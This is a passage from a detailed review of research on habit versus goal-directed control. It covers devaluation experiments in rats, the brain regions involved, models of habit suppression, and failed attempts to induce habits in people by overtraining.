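Extended training can show whether rats on a sparse schedule have already formed a habit or have not yet learned what pressing produces. More training should strengthen a habit, but it should make rats goal-directed if they are still learning what pressing produces. Garr and colleagues found that the rats became goal-directed. Hu and colleagues report that, in this comparison, moderately trained rats responded to devaluation on a random interval averaging fifteen seconds but not on one averaging forty-five. After extended training, the rats on the longer interval also responded.

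So on some schedules, practice moves behaviour from apparent habit to goal-directed action, the reverse of what Adams found. This raises a doubt about the 1983 comparison of ratio and interval schedules. Its interval-trained rats were insensitive to devaluation after only sixty rewards, but this may have been because they were slow to learn what the lever did, not because they had formed a habit.

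Both changes could occur in the same animal at different times. The study by Iguchi and colleagues described earlier is consistent with this, since rats responded to devaluation after eight days of interval training but not after two or sixteen. Hu and colleagues propose a similar course, in which animals on sparse schedules first fail to notice the connection, then become goal-directed, then turn habitual once their performance has settled. An experimenter who tests at only two points could therefore see training increase sensitivity, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the points chosen.

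Garr, Delamater and colleagues tested ratio schedules again in 2021 and found no sign of the last stage. Their rats' goal-directed control seemed to grow with training, on both fixed and random ratios. It also survived extended training in which every press earned food, whether the researchers devalued the food by satiety or by illness. Adams had seen it disappear on a ratio schedule after 500 rewarded presses. The experiments are nearly forty years apart and differ in many details, but the newer one makes it hard to treat his result as a general rule about repetition.

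### When the rat can count on the food

Most habits outside the laboratory begin with a particular cue, such as the sight of the front door or the end of a meal. A rat in the usual experiment has no such cue. The lever is available throughout a session of half an hour or more, and the rat can press it at any time.

Bouton and his colleagues, led by Eric Thrailkill, therefore trained rats to press during a thirty-second tone, when pressing earned pellets at random intervals averaging thirty seconds. Pressing at other times earned nothing. The rats soon pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and rarely outside it. Different groups had 4, 22 or 66 sessions before the researchers paired the pellets with illness. This devaluation reduced pressing in all three groups. The 66-session group had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, although rats that press freely without a tone can become habitual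 after about 360.

Rate correlation could explain this. A rat that presses and eats during the tone, then does neither when the tone stops, gets repeated evidence that pressing and food go together. But when the researchers lengthened the tone to eight minutes, extended training did produce a habit, even though the rats still pressed and ate during the tone and did neither when it stopped.

The longer tone allowed the rats to press for longer without a break and ensured that they earned at least one pellet during every tone. They had earned nothing in about half of the thirty-second tones, because the random interval was often longer than the tone. The next experiment separated these two changes by using thirty-second tones for all the rats. One group could always earn at least one pellet in each tone, while the other earned pellets in only half of them, sometimes getting several in the same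 tone. The researchers equalised the total number of rewarded presses. The rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while the others remained goal-directed.

The same difference appeared in later experiments with six-second tones and much more frequent food. The group with uncertain rewards again had as many rewarded tones as the group with certain rewards, plus unrewarded ones. In one version, the rewarded tones were spaced the same in both groups, and the extra tones came in between. In another, the time from one tone to the next was the same in both groups, so the uncertain group's rewarded tones were further apart. Averaged over the two versions, only the rats with certain rewards pressed as much after devaluation as their controls did. Uncertainty therefore seems to have an effect that the number of rewards doesn't explain.

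Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action when its result becomes predictable, and that an action performed without attention becomes a habit. His explanation borrows from John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory of how animals learn about signals. They proposed that an animal attends to a signal while it is still learning what the signal means, and attends less as the signal becomes reliable. Consistent with this, rats keep turning towards a light that is followed by food half the time, but largely stop turning towards one that is always followed by food.

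The account could also explain habits on ordinary interval schedules, where the rat cannot predict when each pellet will arrive. The box itself may work as one very long cue, because every session in it has contained plenty of pellets.

Two findings are harder to explain with the attention account. Garr and colleagues' fixed intervals made the timing of food more predictable, yet goal-directed control became stronger. The account might still hold if what matters is predicting whether food will come, rather than when, but Bouton's experiments did not test that distinction. The second finding is from Bouton's own laboratory, which used the arrival of the lever as the signal instead of a tone. Rats trained this way formed habits whether every arrival led to food or only some did. Bouton suggests that a lever sliding into the box is so noticeable that an occasional lack of reward does little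 to weaken it as a signal, but he acknowledges that the reason is not fully understood.

Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) introduced the lever procedure in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*. In each trial a lever came out of the wall, the rat pressed it five times, the reward arrived and the lever withdrew. This is a ratio schedule with certain and nearly immediate rewards, so it should favour goal-directed action according to the correlation and contiguity theories. In one experiment, the researchers tested rats after 5, 17 and 43 sessions. Those working for sugar solution were insensitive to devaluation by satiety at all three tests. Rats that pressed five times for sugar on a lever that was always present were sensitive to devaluation, so the lever's arrival appears to have been important.

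The type of reward made a surprising difference. In all three satiety tests, rats that worked for grain pellets with the same moving lever pressed less after eating their fill of pellets. But they did not press less when the researchers devalued the pellets with illness instead, or broke the link between pressing and food by adding free rewards. The rats were therefore goal-directed by the satiety measure but habitual by the other two. Each group in the experiment with three tests had only five rats, and Vandaele and colleagues say that they cannot yet explain the inconsistency. It is a reason for caution when comparing studies that devalued the reward in different ways, as most summaries of this literature have to do.

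### Rich and sparse schedules

Hu and colleagues also studied the frequency of reward, using two levers that appeared one at a time. One lever produced food pellets and the other a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. In the first experiment, rats in a rich group could earn a reward every fifteen seconds on average, while those in a lean group progressed gradually to one every ninety seconds. Both groups trained for fifteen sessions. The researchers then paired one reward with illness so that they could compare how much each rat pressed for a reward it still liked and for one it no longer liked.

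The lean group pressed less for the devalued reward, but the rich group did not. This appears to contradict Garr and colleagues, whose rats were more goal-directed when food came often. However, the rich group had also earned about 1,400 rewards in total, compared with 470 for the lean group. The evidence that the groups differed is also weaker than it looks from their separate results, because a direct test of whether devaluation had affected one group more than the other gave a p-value of 0.09.

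In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the groups' reward totals. They shortened the rich group's turns with each lever to about a minute, so it earned 470 rewards, and extended the lean group's to about twenty-four minutes, so it earned 1,400. Devaluation now reduced pressing overall, with no sign of a difference between the groups. Across the two experiments, rats stopped responding to devaluation only if their training had combined both a large number of rewards and a high rate of reward.

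The comparison between 1,400 and 470 rewards on the rich schedule is the closest these experiments come to testing overtraining, and its result agrees with Adams's. But the two groups belonged to separate experiments, and the one with fewer rewards also had shorter turns at the lever. Long uninterrupted pressing still can't be the whole explanation, because the lean group stayed goal-directed through turns of twenty-four minutes.

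In a third experiment, each rat had a rich lever and a lean lever that delivered the same pellets. The rats earned about 235 pellets from the rich lever and 700 from the lean one. After illness had put some of the rats off the pellets, those rats pressed both levers less than the control rats did, and the difference was larger on the rich lever. But they kept up a larger share of their usual pressing on the rich lever than on the lean one. A lingering taste for the pellets is an unlikely reason, because these rats had all stopped eating them by the end of the devaluation treatment.

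Those two results are compatible if goal-directed and habitual control can both contribute to the same action, as in Perez and Dickinson's model, rather than each action being one or the other. For example, if the rich lever had a goal-directed strength of 0.6 and a habit strength of 0.3, and the lean lever had strengths of 0.4 and 0.1, devaluation would remove the goal-directed part and cut pressing from 0.9 to 0.3 on the rich lever and from 0.5 to 0.1 on the lean one. Pressing would fall more on the rich lever but remain higher there. Hu and colleagues propose on this basis that frequent reward builds both strengths faster, but they describe the idea as speculative. Their rats were all male, and they cite evidence that females form habits sooner under the same training.

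The third experiment's result also conflicts with Holland's, since these rats got the same food from both levers and remained goal-directed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the different schedules on the two levers helped the rats tell the levers apart. Anything that gives an animal a reason to distinguish between its actions, whether a different food or a different pace of reward, may slow habit formation.

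The experiments support the following effects, with varying degrees of confidence.

| Condition | Usual effect | Evidence | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training with one action, on an interval schedule | Favours habit | Manusky and colleagues; Paget-Blanc and colleagues | Garr and colleagues found goal-directed action after extensive interval training |
| More training on a ratio schedule | Unclear | Adams found habit; Garr, Delamater and colleagues did not | The procedures differed |
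| An interval schedule instead of a ratio schedule | Favours habit | Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams | Rats with little training may not yet know what pressing produces |
| Food that follows the action after a delay | Reduces sensitivity to devaluation | Urcelay and Jonkman | This may be poor learning rather than habit |
| A tone during which food is certain | Favours habit after long training | Bouton | With an arriving lever as the cue, habits form even if food is uncertain |
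| A tone during which food is uncertain | Prevents or delays habit | Bouton | The role of attention is inferred from behaviour |
| Many rewards at a high rate | Favours habit | Hu and colleagues | The direct comparison between groups was not significant |
| Two actions that earn different foods | Prevents or delays habit | Colwill and Rescorla; Kosaki and Dickinson | Many frequent rewards may overcome the protection |

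## Whether goal-directed control survives once a habit forms

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a food it now rejects may have lost the knowledge that the lever produces that food, or it may still have that knowledge while something else drives the pressing. A single devaluation test gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can let a habit form and then change something that teaches the rat nothing about the lever. If the rat then presses less for the devalued food in an extinction test, it must have kept the knowledge when the habit formed.

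### The brain regions involved

Most of the brain research concerns four regions. Two are in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from much of the cortex. The dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, supports goal-directed action, and the dorsolateral striatum, further out, supports habit. The other two are neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Researchers usually associate the prelimbic cortex with goal-directed action and the infralimbic cortex with habit.

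In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained two groups of rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules. One group had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, and the control group had surgery without the damage. Lithium chloride put both groups off sucrose equally, but in extinction only the rats with damage pressed less. In a second experiment, damage to the dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect. By contrast, Yin and other colleagues reported in 2005 that dorsomedial damage made rats insensitive to devaluation after training that normally leaves them goal-directed.

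Damage to the two prefrontal regions produced a similar contrast. After surgery, each rat learned to press two levers, each in a different box and for a different reward. It earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. The researchers then let the rats eat their fill of one reward and tested both levers in extinction.

| Rats | Lightly trained lever | Heavily trained lever |
|---|---|---|
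| No damage | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
| Prelimbic damage | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic damage | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Dolan and Dayan consider this pattern a strong case that goal-directed performance needs the prelimbic cortex, and that habits need the infralimbic cortex to come to override it. But the levers differed in reward schedule as well as in amount of training. Most rewards from the heavily trained lever came on an interval schedule, while all rewards from the other came on ratio schedules. This difference may have contributed to the habit in the undamaged rats, though it can't explain why damage to the two regions had opposite effects.

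The anatomy only partly fits this division. Dolan and Dayan point out that the prelimbic cortex connects with the dorsomedial striatum, but anatomists know of no direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. Any influence between those two would have to pass through other regions.

In all these experiments except parts of the 2005 work, the damage came before training. Rats without a working dorsolateral striatum or infralimbic cortex may never have formed a habit, so their behaviour cannot show whether knowledge of the outcome survives once a habit forms.

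### Silencing a region after training

A drug that temporarily silences a brain region solves this problem, because the experimenter can give it after the habit has formed. *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (Coutureau and Killcross, 2003) used this method and found that the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Silencing a brain region cannot teach a rat which food a lever produces, so the overtrained rats must have kept that knowledge while it was not controlling their pressing.

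Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to inhibit the infralimbic cortex in mice each time they made a habitual press. The mice became sensitive to a change in the relationship between pressing and reward. This is weaker evidence that old knowledge survives, because the mice could have learned the new relationship while it was in force. The study also found that infralimbic activity carried information about the results of presses during goal-directed action but not during habit, so the region's role is not limited to habits.

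The infralimbic cortex seems not to serve only habits. Shipman (2019), in *The Role Of The Prelimbic, Infralimbic, And Cerebellar Cortices In Operant Behavior*, trained rats extensively on one response in one box and, near the end of that training, began training them on a second response in another box. An aversion to the pellets reduced both responses, so both were goal-directed. Silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced only the lightly trained response. Silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced the heavily trained one, even though it was still goal-directed.

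Bouton, who worked on these experiments, concludes that the infralimbic cortex may be important for any extensively trained behaviour, habitual or not. Alternatively, the heavily trained response may have been partly habitual, and silencing the infralimbic cortex may have removed only the habitual part.

Shipman's work on the cerebellum, a brain region best known for coordinating movement, also gave mixed results. Among rats that had learned two responses, silencing part of the cerebellum reduced pressing only in those with an aversion to the food. Researchers often attribute the pressing that remains after devaluation to habit, so this looked like evidence that the cerebellum helps produce habits. But the same treatment had no effect on rats that had learned a single response and performed it out of habit.

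Silencing the infralimbic cortex can even turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Broomer found this in *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, using a response that rats had learned as goal-directed in one place and habitual in another. Silencing had no effect on a response that rats had practised only briefly, in a single place. Broomer suggests that the region helps an animal switch between two conflicting things it has learned. That could explain effects in both directions, but it does not by itself predict whether silencing the region will make a rat's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed.

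### Inflammation that prevented habits

In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025), Abiero, Gladding and colleagues inflamed the dorsomedial striatum of rats by injecting a bacterial toxin. In the main test of habit, 23 rats with inflammation and 18 controls pressed a single lever for sucrose, in two sessions a day for eight days. After the first presses, rewards came on random interval schedules. The groups earned similar numbers of rewards. After lithium was used to make some of the rats averse to sucrose, the controls showed no significant drop in pressing, but the rats with inflammation clearly pressed less. Comparing the two effects directly gave a p-value of 0.043, which is fairly modest evidence that the groups differed.

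The inflamed rats were also more motivated. Before the devaluation, all the rats spent three days on a schedule that required five more presses for each successive reward, and the inflamed rats kept pressing for longer. Abiero and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because higher motivation usually speeds up habit formation. But the rats that persisted longer also had more experience of a schedule on which extra pressing brought extra food, which could have helped keep them goal-directed.

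Inflaming the dorsomedial striatum strengthens goal-directed control, which is surprising because damaging the same region abolishes it. The inflamed tissue contained more astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons and influence their activity, and rats with more of them were more selective in their pressing. In slices of brain tissue, neurons from the inflamed region seemed harder to activate. Abiero and colleagues then switched on a signalling pathway in the astrocytes of other rats, which made nearby neurons easier to activate and abolished the rats' sensitivity to devaluation. Goal-directed control therefore seems to depend on the pattern of activity in the dorsomedial striatum, not just the amount.

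Inflammation of the striatum is common in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. Many researchers attribute compulsive behaviour to excessive habit, but Abiero and colleagues suggest that some of it may be goal-directed action in the wrong circumstances. Like the earlier lesion studies, their experiment cannot show whether goal-directed control survives once a habit forms, because the inflammation began before training and prevented a habit rather than reversing one.

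### Surprises that reverse a habit

Bouton and his colleagues have reversed habits without interfering with the brain. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever for either grain or sucrose pellets until the pressing was habitual. Half of them then had a single session in which the lever produced the other kind of pellet. Next, the researchers devalued the original pellets for some rats in each group by pairing the pellets with illness. This reduced pressing in the rats that had experienced the swap, but not in those whose reward had never changed. The rats could not have learned during the swapped session that the lever produced the original pellets, because it produced only the other kind then.

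An unexpected meal had the same effect. After the researchers had established the habit and devalued the pellets, some rats spent half an hour in their home cages with a different kind of food pellet, just before the extinction test. Among these rats, those with an aversion to the lever's pellets pressed less than those without. Eating alone would not explain this difference, because both groups had eaten. Rats that had no unexpected meal showed no such difference. Since the home cage had no lever, the rats could not have learned about pressing during the meal, so this is very good evidence that the habitual rats still knew what pressing produced.

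Bouton's group found the third kind of surprise while investigating Shipman's puzzling result. Her heavily trained rats should have formed a habit, and the group suspected that the second response had reversed it. The first response was habitual when they left out the second response or introduced it only after training on the first had finished. It was goal-directed when they mixed sessions of the second response in with the last sessions of the first, even if the two responses earned different foods. Free pellets in the other box, without any second response, were also enough to make the first response goal-directed.

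This last effect may not be general. The rats in the prefrontal lesion experiment also began pressing a second lever in a second box during their last days of training, but those without lesions remained habitual on the first lever. The two procedures differed in several ways, including the method of devaluation, and it is not clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Habits in a new place

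A change of place can also restore goal-directed control. Bouton describes experiments he ran with Steinfeld in sets of boxes that looked, smelled and felt different. The researchers devalued the food in every box they would later use for testing, in case the rats' aversion was itself tied to one place.

In the first experiments, rats had either a little or a lot of training in box A. The researchers then let them press without reward in box B until they had almost stopped. When the rats returned to box A, pressing recovered, and it was goal-directed in the lightly trained rats and habitual in the heavily trained ones. But when other rats were tested in a third box, C, the recovered pressing was goal-directed even after extensive training. The heavily trained rats had also been goal-directed in box B while their pressing declined, so the habit appeared only in the box where the rats had formed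 it.

Later experiments left out the extinction stage. Rats trained briefly to press a lever in box A, which made their pressing goal-directed, and then trained for much longer in box B, where it became a habit. After devaluation, pressing was habitual in box B but goal-directed in box A. In a similar experiment, pressing was also goal-directed in box C, where the rats had never earned food, so the habit did not carry over to a new place.

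Bouton thinks this arrangement is useful to an animal. In a familiar place, where the usual response has worked many times, a habit leaves working memory free for other things. In an unfamiliar place, the same response may have different results, and an animal acting with its goal in mind is better able to learn them.

### Erasure or suppression

Bouton's explanation relies on an older discovery about extinction, in which a response fades because it no longer earns food. The response can return if the animal moves to a different place, if enough time passes, or if the experimenter delivers free food. Extinction must therefore preserve the original learning and add new learning that suppresses it. The new learning is more closely tied to the place where it happened than the original learning is.

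He proposes that habits suppress goal-directed control in much the same way. The rat first learns that pressing produces food. With long practice it also learns to press in response to the situation, and this second association, when active, inhibits the first. The second association depends on the place, so it is inactive in a different box, and the rat's knowledge of the outcome governs its behaviour again. Unexpected food might have the same effect because it makes a familiar situation seem different, or because it draws the rat's attention back to its pressing.

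Broomer's work offers some support for the comparison. In the same rats whose actions turned into habits, silencing the infralimbic cortex also interfered with the extinction of a learned fear. The infralimbic cortex therefore appears to be involved in both kinds of suppression, although the two could still work differently.

The weak point in Bouton's account is that so much can count as a change of context. He includes time, drugs, hunger, stress and the animal's other behaviour. If a surprising meal also counts, one could explain almost any return of goal-directed control by saying afterwards that the context had changed. But researchers can test at least one prediction from the comparison with extinction, which is that goal-directed control should return if a rat simply spends a long time away from the lever.

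Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, explain the loss of goal-directed control differently. In their rate-correlation model, the rat updates its goal-directed strength, g, by combining the latest correlation between pressing and reward with an average of earlier ones. Their main simulations give the two equal weight:

g = 0.5 × latest correlation + 0.5 × average past correlation

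Suppose, using invented figures, that the correlation is 0.6 for the first 100 updates and zero for the next 900. The average falls to 0.06 and g to 0.03. The rat has lost almost all of its earlier knowledge, and this part of the model has no other record from which to restore it. Bouton reads the theory as assuming that habit learning erases knowledge of the outcome. In these equations, the weakening correlation reduces g, not the growth of the habit, but the knowledge still disappears.

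The model can explain the effects of practice, schedule and choice described earlier, but it explains the reversals much less well. A meal in the home cage involves no presses, so it adds nothing to the correlation between pressing and food. Free pellets in another box also arrive without pressing, so they should weaken the correlation if they affect it at all. The equations also don't allow a rat to have a low g in box B and a high g in box A at the same stage of training.

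Two kinds of control can exist side by side without habit formation erasing goal-directed control. Bouton notes that earlier versions of the theory, by Dickinson and others, kept separate memories for actions and habits. Perez and Dickinson's version could perhaps do the same if the rate correlation determined how well a rat learns what pressing produces, and something else determined whether the rat uses that knowledge.

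If the knowledge survives, a habit might make it harder to detect without suppressing it. Suppose habit and goal-directed control each add to the pressing rate, and moving to a new box weakens only the habit. Devaluation should then remove the same number of presses per minute in both boxes, though that number would be a larger share of the total in the new one. If the habit suppresses goal-directed control, devaluation should remove more presses in the new box. Bouton's rats showed an effect of devaluation in one box and none in the other, which favours suppression. However, a small effect is harder to detect when rats press fast, so the best test would compare the size of the drop in the two boxes directly.

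## Attempts to produce habits by training people

Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits by overtraining people than by overtraining rats or mice. One experiment in 2009 appeared to succeed, but larger studies using the same task have not repeated the result.

### A habit after three days

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for people in a brain scanner. An abstract image on the screen showed which button was active. One button earned M&Ms, and another earned corn chips. Rewards came on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds, and people could press as often as they liked. One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other had four sessions a day for three days, six times as much practice. Each person then ate one of the foods until it was no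 longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute extinction test.

The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in the 31 people analysed. The groups had pressed at similar rates by the end of training and reported a similar loss of liking for the food, so differences in pressing rate or liking can't explain the result. Tricomi and colleagues compare this kind of behaviour to stepping out of a lift when the doors open on the wrong floor.

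In the three-day group, the appearance of the images triggered more activity in the right posterior putamen as training went on. This part of the striatum roughly corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rats, which supports habit. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex rose as people waited for the next reward, and this rise showed no clear change with practice. Tricomi and colleagues suggest that people still kept track of the reward even after their pressing had become habitual. This agrees with the evidence that overtrained rats still know what a lever produces.

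### Repeating the experiment

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments with 304 people in total. None showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

| Task | People | Training compared | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Not significant |
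| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not significant (p = 0.062) |
| Press keys to win coins, some of which later cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Not significant |
| The 2009 task, in New York | 64 | One or three days | Not significant |
| The 2009 task, in Amsterdam | 51 | One or three days | Not significant |

In the shock experiment, the researchers devalued one shock by disconnecting its electrodes from the person's wrist. People then responded 74% less to the signal for that shock and 2% less to the other signal. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. People with 48 trials per signal seemed less sensitive to devaluation than those with four, but people with 96 trials did not. A habit that strengthened steadily with training would not produce this pattern. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History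 of Early-Life Stress* also found no effect of giving people five times as much avoidance training in a single session.

The New York and Amsterdam experiments are the most informative because they copied the 2009 procedure closely. People in the three-day groups pressed about 8,600 times on average in New York and 11,400 times in Amsterdam. Like the one-day groups, they still pressed less for the food they had eaten their fill of. In each city, the data were nearly four times as probable if training length did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did.

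de Wit and colleagues also discovered a difference in the instructions. They reminded people every day that they could stop pressing for a food they no longer wanted. Tricomi and colleagues had given this instruction only on the first day, so their one-day group had heard it shortly before the test and their three-day group two days earlier. Perhaps the three-day group had simply forgotten that they were free to stop.

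Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then repeated the 2009 task with more than 300 people at four laboratories, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*. The team included all three researchers from the original study. They preregistered the main analysis, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Training length made no significant difference at any site. When they combined their results with those of the 2009 study and its two earlier replications, the effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. Habit theory predicts a difference in this direction, but chance could easily produce one of this size (p = 0.23).

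All these replications took place outside a scanner, where people might be less stressed and distracted. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, therefore tested 123 people in a scanner. A journal had accepted their plan before they began. They gave the instructions at the start of the first day, much as in the original, and still found no effect of training length. This makes it unlikely that the scanner or the timing of the instructions can reliably produce the 2009 result. The original finding may have been a chance result in a small sample.

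These failures do not necessarily contradict the rat experiments. The 2009 task offered a reward about every ten seconds during roughly five minutes of active time per session, so people could earn at most about 380 rewards over three days, or 190 for each food. Adams's rats appeared habitual after earning 500 rewards with one lever. People also had two actions that earned different foods, which often keeps rats goal-directed.

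Three days of training may also be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, whereas laboratory training concentrates practice in a few long sessions. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254.

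### Early habits or failed devaluation

Pool, Gera and their colleagues offered another explanation, which is that one day of training had already produced habits in many people. If so, two more days could add little. To examine individuals, they calculated how much more each person cut back on the devalued food than on the other one:

index = (V₂ − V₁) − (D₂ − D₁)

V₁ and V₂ are a person's pressing rates for the still-valued food before and after devaluation, and D₁ and D₂ are the rates for the devalued food. Someone who pressed four times a second for both foods, then slowed to once a second for the devalued one, would score (4 − 4) − (1 − 4) = 3. A score near zero means devaluation made no difference.

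A statistical method that groups people with similar scores identified two groups in each study. Most people were in the group with scores near zero, including most of those who had trained for only one day. Pool and colleagues also found that people with little anxiety-related stress seemed goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training, while highly stressed people seemed habitual from the start. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

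Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that the people near zero were mostly still pursuing the food. If habits strengthen with repetition, three days of training should produce stronger habits than one, and a good test should detect the difference. A habit seems unlikely to reach full strength in a single session. They think it more plausible that many people still wanted the snacks after eating a bowl of them.

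The researchers tested this idea by replacing food with money. People pressed keys to win pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. One group trained for one day and the other for three, on the usual ten-second interval schedule. The researchers then announced that one of the two items would now reduce the person's earnings. This method did not require people to be full, and they could not save the devalued reward for later. The analysis included 107 people, after the exclusion of 16 who had not learned which image went with which reward.

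Their preregistered analyses gave these results:

- Both groups pressed much less for the item that now cost them money, and the drop did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.17). The evidence that training length made no difference was weak, however, with a Bayes factor of only 1.6. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and 1 would favour neither.
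- They had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group. The analysis again found two groups, but 71 people were in the more sensitive one and only 36 in the other, and even most of the 36 scored above zero.
- The more sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. If anything, practice had made people more goal-directed.
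- Stress did not predict who kept pressing.

The remaining analyses were exploratory. People who rated the devalued item as less unpleasant tended to keep pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier datasets and found that people whose liking for the devalued food had fallen less, relative to their liking for the other food, changed their pressing less. The rank correlations were 0.32 in the new data, 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. Changes in hunger did not predict pressing in either earlier study.

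These correlations are real but modest. Squaring them suggests that the ratings account for 4% to 10% of the variation in how people ranked on the index. A single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants something, so the true relationship could be stronger. Still, the reanalysis does not show that failed devaluation explains most of the apparent habits.

A score near zero is poor evidence of habit. Some people in the "insensitive" group had never pressed for the devalued item during the test. Someone who had pressed only 0.2 times a second to begin with would score just 0.2 even if they stopped completely.

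One weakness of the experiment with money is that it changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, without a comparison group that ate to fullness. Announcing a financial loss might also make people think about their goals and suppress a habit that would persist if they had eaten to fullness instead. The researchers reply that some experiments have found an effect of training despite also devaluing rewards by instruction.

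Some brain evidence supports the view that people differ in more than how well devaluation worked on them. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, patterns of brain activity during early learning predicted how 199 people would behave in a later devaluation test. Because this activity came before devaluation, failed devaluation can't have caused it. But the activity might reflect how much people enjoyed the food or how engaged they were with the task, either of which could also keep them pressing. Gera and colleagues found no link between training-related changes in the putamen and individual habits.

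### Paying people to stop pressing

Testing for habits by changing what an action causes avoids the difficulty of making a reward unwanted. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used this method, with 50, 57 and 147 people.

Participants saw a shape on the screen and could press its key once a second. During training, a press had a 60% chance of producing coins, and not pressing produced nothing. In the first and third experiments, participants practised over three days, with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance of producing coins, but a second without a press had a 90% chance. Over two minutes, a participant could expect 72 rewards from pressing every second and 108 from never pressing.

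In the first experiment, people pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training. During the test, they pressed in 38% of the seconds for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other. The second experiment also found no effect of extra practice.

In the first experiment, an exploratory analysis of only each person's first test suggested that extra practice might make people more persistent (p = 0.06). The third experiment repeated this comparison as a preregistered analysis with nearly three times as many people and found little evidence of an effect (p = 0.38).

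Some people kept pressing, but they tended to be those who still believed that pressing produced the coins, so their behaviour was goal-directed but based on a mistaken belief.

People also kept receiving coins during these tests, so they could discover within seconds that waiting earned more. A brief habitual response at the start would hardly affect a two-minute average. The experiments therefore show that people with extra practice can adapt as well as people without it, but they do not rule out that the practice produced a habit.

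### Responding before there is time to think

The 2009 task and the contingency tests let people press at their own pace. If a habit prompts the wrong action, someone with enough time can notice and stop it. Forced-response experiments limit that time by fixing when the person must respond and varying how long beforehand the stimulus appears.

Hardwick and colleagues used this method in 2019. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants learned which response went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People who had trained for longer mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had little time to prepare, which Molinero and colleagues put at 300 to 600 milliseconds.

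For example, suppose that there are four keys and that the new response takes 600 milliseconds to prepare. The old response takes 550 milliseconds after short practice but only 350 after long practice.

| Time to prepare | After long practice | After short practice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | Guess | Guess |
| 450 milliseconds | Old response | Guess |
| 900 milliseconds | New response | New response |

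At 450 milliseconds, the person with long practice presses the old key every time, whereas someone guessing would press it about a quarter of the time. At 200 and 900 milliseconds, the person with long practice behaves like the one with less practice, so a slower test would miss the effect of practice.

Hardwick's test changed which response was correct, not whether people wanted an outcome. On its own, it shows that an old response can persist, which is only part of what defines a habit. But Molinero and colleagues report that Luque and colleagues found a related effect with outcome devaluation. After three days of training, people chose the right response for their new goal. When they had to respond within half a second, switching to that response slowed them more if they had practised the old one extensively. This effect disappeared when they had four seconds to respond.

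*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they responded after two and a half to three seconds. If overtraining had only weakened people's ability to pursue a goal, they should have kept making errors when they had more time.

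Together, these experiments suggest that training can create a fast response that slower, goal-directed control normally overrides. Long practice might therefore change what people do in a hurry without changing their deliberate choices. This could explain why self-paced devaluation tests so often find no effect of training. Those tests also cannot rule out habits that people are suppressing.

But time pressure does not always reveal a habit. In de Wit's shock and noise experiments, each signal lasted 0.75 seconds, and people had to press the pedal before it ended. In the coin experiment, each picture appeared for a second during the test. In Amsterdam, people took a second test after the extinction test, with each image on screen for 0.8 seconds. They pressed about 22 times for the food they preferred and fewer than three times for the other, regardless of how long they had trained. People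 may still have had enough time in these tests to suppress a habit.

Another possibility is that withholding a response is easier than choosing a different one. Du and Haith found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond. In devaluation tests, people usually have to withhold a response, whereas in Hardwick's test they had to make a different one. Researchers could test whether the 2009 task creates hidden habits by training people on it and then giving them less than half a second to choose between the two keys.

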